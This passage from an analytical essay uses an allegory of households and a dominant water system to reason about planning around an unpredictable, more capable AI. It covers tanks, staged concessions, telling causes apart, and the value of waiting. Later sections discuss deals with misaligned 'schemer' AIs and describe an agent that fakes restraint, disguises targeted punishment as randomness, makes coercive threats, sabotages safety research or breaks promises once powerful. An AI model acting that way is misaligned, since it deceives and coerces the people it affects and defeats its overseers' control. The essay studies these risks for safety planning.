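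There is stronger evidence that current models rarely randomize well without outside help, since several teams have found the same failure in different models. The main uncertainty is whether this holds for the largest current models, which those experiments didn't include. Programs built for poker or Stratego are a clear exception, because they learned to randomize in games where being predictable is a disadvantage.

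For far more capable agents, the most likely source of apparently capricious behaviour seems to be a coherent plan that people can't follow, at least in matters the agent cares about. Incoherence ranks second, but could rank first in how the agent treats people who barely affect its aims. Strategic randomization would probably be limited to particular uses, and madman tactics seem the least likely. This ranking is tentative because it rests mainly on arguments about what training rewards, and no such agent exists to test it on. If models kept getting better at long projects without becoming more consistent from one project to the next, incoherence should rank first.

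## How should people plan around an unpredictable stronger agent?

Households in the valley have to decide what to plant before they know why the water system behaves as it does. Each possible cause calls for a different plan, but storing water helps in every case.

### Learning the odds and changing them

If the system randomizes strategically, the households can use its refusal rate to work out how much water to store. Suppose it has a one-in-five chance of refusing each day's request, independently of other days, and a household's tank refills whenever a request succeeds. A household with a tank that holds two days' supply has about a 44 per cent chance of running dry at least once in a 90-day season, compared with about 2 per cent for a four-day tank.

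The households can also lower the inspection rate by making stolen water less valuable to them, which is less painful than a harsher penalty. Suppose they build tanks that halve its value. The gain from undetected cheating falls from 2 to 1, and with the penalty still at 4, the system needs to inspect only one day in five instead of one in three. The households should make sure the system knows about the tanks so that it can adjust its inspection rate.

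### Paying for restraint a little at a time

A household facing madman tactics can get the figures for the assurance calculation by asking its neighbours whether those who gave in fared better than those who resisted.

Even if the neighbours' experience is encouraging, the agent's restraint may not last, so it is safer to concede in stages. Suppose the system threatens to shut off a family's water unless they give up a field worth 20. If they hand over a quarter of the field each season, they risk only 5 before finding out whether the system keeps its word. The system also has a reason to keep its word while it expects more land, but that reason disappears after the last quarter. Handing over a share of each harvest instead, with no fixed end date, would avoid this problem.

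The family should also look for guarantees that hold even if the agent's behaviour changes. A neighbouring valley could hold a deposit from the system and pay it to the family if the water stops. A dominant agent may be able to override such an arrangement, so the best guarantees are ones it can't quickly undo, such as water already stored in the family's tank.

### Preparing for an incoherent agent as for a drought

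If the system's goals are incoherent, the households should treat its conduct as a hazard. The average refusal rate is less useful here, because refusals may come in clusters. Suppose a drive for conservation governs the system one week in five, so that it refuses every request in those weeks and grants all others. It refuses as often as the randomizer does, but a household needs a much larger tank to get through a week of refusals.

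| Size of tank | Chance of running dry in a season if refusals are random each day | Chance if refusals last whole weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 44% | 95% |
| 4 days | 2% | 95% |
| 7 days | Under 0.1% | 35% |
| 14 days | Almost zero | 7% |

Reserves run out eventually, so the households should also limit how much they can lose at once. They could plant several crops that need water at different times. They should be especially wary of steps they can't reverse, such as selling the pump from an old well to pay for sprinklers that run only on the system's water.

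An agreement with an incoherent agent may not last either. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* warns that a "schemer", an AI system that secretly works against its developers, might agree to a deal in one context and fail to act on it in another, or that only one of its personas might want the deal. One remedy it suggests is to have the AI write a short summary of the agreement, which people then put at the start of its later tasks. The households could attach such a summary to every request. This might help with a system that forgets or runs as many copies, but a system that no longer cares about the goal behind the agreement could ignore the summary.

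### Telling the sources apart

Three observations can help the households work out which kind of agent they are dealing with.

| | When the households' payoffs change | From one decision to the next | After a concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic randomization | Its frequencies shift to match | Each decision is independent of the last | No particular change |
| Madman tactics | Threats follow whatever the agent wants conceded | Harsh treatment clusters around defiance | Harsh treatment stops, if the agent wants the tactic to work |
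| Incoherent goals | Frequencies stay put, or shift for unrelated reasons | Often streaks, or changes with context | Harsh treatment may continue |

A household can check whether the system's daily answers are independent by counting how often the answer differs from the previous day's. If the system refuses one request in five at random, the answer should change about 28 times in 90 days. If refusals last whole weeks, it should change only about four times. This test can't identify every incoherent agent, because one whose drives have no settled weights might decide each case afresh and produce a record that looks just like a lottery's.

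A capable agent could fake all three signs. If it knew the households were watching its inspection rate, it could adjust the rate to seem responsive. If it wanted to drive out five families, it could hide the grudge in a lottery that shut them off slightly more often than the rest. And it could spare everyone who concedes until nobody has anything left to give up, much as Borah's kings waited for the last round. The agent gives up the most when it fakes restraint, because the households get their water for as long as it pretends.

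People can learn little from short records, even when nobody is faking. Suppose the households build their tanks and want to know whether the inspection rate has fallen from one day in three to one in five. One household would need about 170 days of records from before the change and another 170 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Forty households could collect that much data in five days before and five days after by pooling their logs, provided that the system makes a separate random draw for each household.

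Concessions are rarer than inspections, so they provide less data. Suppose a selective agent attacks after 10% of concessions and an erratic one after 50%. Three concessions without an attack would then multiply the odds that the agent is selective by nearly six. But an agent that had decided to behave well for exactly three rounds would leave the same record.

### A deal or a hedge?

A family usually has to act before it knows which kind of agent it faces. Suppose the agent offers to guarantee the family's water for the season if they lay some pipe. The work costs them 10, and the water is worth 30. A strategic agent, which has reasons to keep its word here, honours the deal with probability 0.9, and an incoherent one with probability 0.4. The family could instead dig a pond, which is worth 8 whatever the agent does.

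The deal is worth 0.9 × 30 − 10 = 17 if the agent is strategic and 0.4 × 30 − 10 = 2 if it is incoherent. If p is the chance that the agent is strategic, the deal's average value is 17p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 15p, which exceeds 8 only when p is greater than 0.4. Since incoherence seems the more likely cause of capricious behaviour in current language models, a family dealing with one may well start with p below 0.4.

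So far, the family loses only its work if the deal is broken. Now suppose the family would stop maintaining its well if it took the deal, so a broken promise would also kill its orchard. The next table shows how confident the family would need to be for different sizes of this extra loss, assuming the pond would save the orchard.

| Extra loss if the system breaks the deal | Chance of a strategic agent above which the deal is better |
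|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.90 |
| 90 or more | The deal is never better |

If a broken deal would lose the family 90, the deal is no better than the pond, even when the agent is certainly strategic. The agent's one-in-ten chance of breaking the deal takes 9 off its average value, lowering it from 17 to 8, which is also the value of the pond.

The family may do better to reduce its possible loss than to study the agent. If it could protect the orchard by maintaining the well for 3, the deal would be the better choice whenever p exceeded 0.6. Without the well, the family would be risking an orchard worth 50, so it would need to trust the agent much more for the deal to be reasonable.

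### When waiting pays

The family could also wait and see how a neighbour's deal turns out. Suppose there is no orchard at risk and p is 0.4, so the deal and the pond are each worth 8. There is a 60 per cent chance that the system will honour the neighbour's deal. If it does, p rises to 0.6 by Bayes' rule, and the same deal is now worth 11 to the family. If it doesn't, p falls to 0.1, the deal is worth only 3.5, and the family digs the pond. The expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.8, so the family should wait if it would lose less than 1.8 from the delay.

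The economist Ben Bernanke developed a general theory of such choices. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1983) argued that investors who can't undo a project have to weigh the extra returns from starting early against what they could learn by waiting. In a working paper with the same title, Bernanke (1980) gave the rule that they should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that the next period's news will reveal the investment as a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. In the family's case, the chance of bad news is 0.4 and the mistake would cost 8 − 3.5 = 4.5, so the product is again 1.8.

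Only bad news matters in this rule, because an investor who hears good news won't regret having started early. Waiting can therefore be right even when a project looks profitable. Bernanke's example is a country that imports energy after its suppliers form a cartel. Energy-hungry machines will be highly productive if the cartel collapses but not if it survives, while energy-saving machines do moderately well in both cases. Investors may build neither for a while, even though both kinds earn something and idle money doesn't, because they expect to know more about the cartel soon. If it survives, they eventually put all their accumulated money into energy-saving machines at once.

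Bernanke adds that uncertainty doesn't affect the decision if it probably won't shrink soon. If the agent's goals will keep changing at random, a family can't use another year of records to predict the following year. It gains nothing by waiting and should choose now between the options it has, perhaps drip irrigation that does fairly well in both wet and dry weeks. Waiting makes sense if something will soon settle the question, such as a new version of the agent next spring.

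The conclusion is different when conditions drift and each change lasts for a while. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel analysed an irreversible project whose costs and benefits keep changing, and found that under reasonable assumptions it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs. An orchard that costs 10 and would return 15 might then be worth postponing, even though it would make a profit today.

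Firms whose government keeps changing its policies are in a position somewhat like the households'. In April 2025, while the United States was imposing large new tariffs, a survey asked nearly 1,000 business executives how policy uncertainty had affected their plans for the next six months. The Atlanta Fed's *Uncertainty over Trade Policy Will Cut Hiring and Investment, Say Business Execs* (2025) reports that 45 per cent expected to cut investment and 40 per cent expected to cut hiring. The survey recorded plans rather than actual cuts, and the question covered taxes, government spending, monetary policy and regulation as well as tariffs.

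*Trade Policy Sentiment and Corporate Investment* (Caldara, Ferrante and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in what firms did. It used a language model to score how executives of US companies talked about tariffs in calls with investors. In 2025, investment growth at firms with a negative view of tariffs averaged about 7.5 percentage points less than at comparable firms. The draft is preliminary, and a negative view may reflect higher costs as much as uncertainty. In about 10 per cent of the negative calls that discussed investment, firms described postponing it, but in about 8 per cent they described bringing it forward to beat the tariffs.

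In *Trade Policy Shocks and Corporate Valuations*, Beyer, Tong and Zhou (2026) tried to separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of trade. After the 2025 shocks, share values fell most at firms that were both more exposed to US trade and more sensitive to uncertainty.

Uncertainty also changes what firms spend money on. Bloom, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *Investment and Subjective Uncertainty*, used a census survey of managers' uncertainty at about 25,000 American manufacturing plants. A two-standard-deviation increase in uncertainty was associated with about 6 per cent less investment. Uncertain plants also relied more on rented equipment and temporary workers, which are easier to give up. Troubled plants may simply have had more uncertain managers, but the shift towards flexible arrangements is what the theory predicts. The households could do the same by renting a pump before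 buying one.

People with less experience of a stronger agent may react to it more strongly. Dibiasi and Erhardt (2025) found in *Young Firms Under Pressure* that younger firms and firms with less experienced managers responded much more strongly to a trade shock than others with similar exposure. They think these firms were still learning how profitable they could be, so each new event changed their expectations more. A family that has just moved to the valley should therefore ask for its neighbours' logs before abandoning an orchard after one bad month.

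Lost investment can also harm the dominant agent. If the water system's goal is large harvests, it does worse when its unpredictability makes families too nervous to plant trees. That gives it a reason to be predictable, but only as long as it needs what the families would grow.

### The kindly master

The calculations so far count only the losses that caprice may cause. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that depending on someone else's arbitrary will is harmful even if that person is always kind. He rejects the common view that freedom means the absence of interference. He says a slave whose master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment and nobody would stop him. The slave has to watch the master's moods, flatter him and avoid giving offence.

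Pettit calls this condition domination. He defines arbitrary power as power whose holder isn't forced to consider the people it affects, so even a perfectly predictable agent can dominate. If the water system granted every request for ten years, the households would still be at its mercy. Publishing its odds wouldn't free them either, because it could change the odds whenever it liked.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the older view, reply that it can already explain what is wrong with the slave's position. A slave who must flatter his master to be left alone isn't free to be rude and also go about his business, which is a loss of freedom in the ordinary sense. He has lost very little freedom if the master would almost certainly leave him alone whatever he did.

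Carter and Kramer seem to be right about how large a tank to build, since that depends only on the chances and sizes of the losses. But their reply works best when the weaker player can be sure the master will stay kind. The households can't know what the system intends, and ten good years wouldn't prevent it from changing. Families might therefore keep quiet about a broken valve for fear of annoying the system, and a calculation based only on water would leave this out.

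Pettit's remedy is to give people control over the power they live under, for example through a body that hears complaints and can overrule that power. Weaker players can't impose this on a dominant agent, but they can reduce its dominance. A working well would do that and also protect the family's orchard.

### Could a bargain with a far more capable AI hold?

Some AI safety researchers have suggested offering misaligned AI systems (ones whose goals conflict with their developers') money or computing power in exchange for cooperation. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes this as a third line of defence, for when developers have failed to give an AI the right goals and can't reliably monitor it.

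*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against making deals with an AI that will later become superintelligent. If people could still shut an AI down, it might promise them a large share of the universe's resources in return for letting it grow. Once it had grown, they couldn't punish it for breaking its word. It probably wouldn't value promises for their own sake, since human honour came from our particular evolution. Even human honour often fails when power is very unequal, as when European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist, though the essay grants that some colonists mostly kept their agreements.

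An honest AI would also have trouble making a deal. In one of the essay's examples, an AI knows that a reckless developer will soon build a rival that would destroy both the first AI and humanity. The first AI has good reason to offer people a fair bargain, but they can't tell whether it is sincere, or whether it is right about what it will want when it is far more capable.

The essay compares them to someone buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer should buy only if he is more than 80 per cent confident that it works. But a clever salesman can tell which customers know about cars, and he saves the broken cars for everyone else. This is a serious problem for the family's calculation about the pipe, because a far more capable agent might honour nine deals in ten with partners who can check on it and none with those who can't.

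Binding deals are possible in theory. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove the other program will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if written in different languages. People can't examine an AI this way, let alone the more capable AI it may become.

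Redwood Research considers deals with AI systems that are too weak to take over. Such an AI has less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future, and it can expect more capable systems with different goals to replace it. It might therefore gain by revealing its own misalignment, reporting security flaws or no longer sabotaging safety research. Because an AI can't sign a legally binding contract, people would pay a foundation whose trustees represent its interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until better tools could show whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The researchers concede in their forum announcement of *Making deals with early schemers* that AIs powerful enough to take over probably wouldn't want this kind of deal.

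These deals shift the risk of being cheated from people to the AI, because the AI delivers first and people fulfil their side later. If the AI reveals a security flaw, people can check it at once, and the AI can't take the information back when it becomes stronger. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people have so much control over AI systems that it may be hard to negotiate credibly with them. An AI might suspect that the offer is a test.

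Incoherence is a bigger obstacle to some deals than to others. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that the difference depends on what people are trying to buy.

| What people want from the AI | How much of its behaviour must be consistent | How soon people could check |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of its misalignment | One copy, on one occasion | Usually at once |
| Useful work | Often many copies, at different times | At once for some tasks, much later for others |
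| A promise not to seize power | Nearly all copies in high-stakes situations, for a long time | Probably only afterwards |

By this reasoning, the households could safely trade a day's labour for a tank of water with a system whose goals might change tomorrow, but they shouldn't sell it their wells in return for a lifetime's supply.

It may also be hard to write the terms of a longer deal. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines ants that have given people a desire to kill anteaters. People start breeding anteaters and releasing them beside the ant colonies so they can kill more of them. The ants couldn't have forbidden anteater farms, because they have no concept of a farm. Conitzer is writing about instructions to AI, but a contract has the same weakness. A family might secure two hours of water a day and never think to rule out something the system could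 do to the soil.

Neither side of the dispute expects an AI that can take over to be a reliable partner. They disagree more about weaker systems, and much depends on whether there will be a period when an AI is capable enough to be worth paying but still too weak to do without people. According to the taxonomy, this period could be very short if AI improves very quickly.
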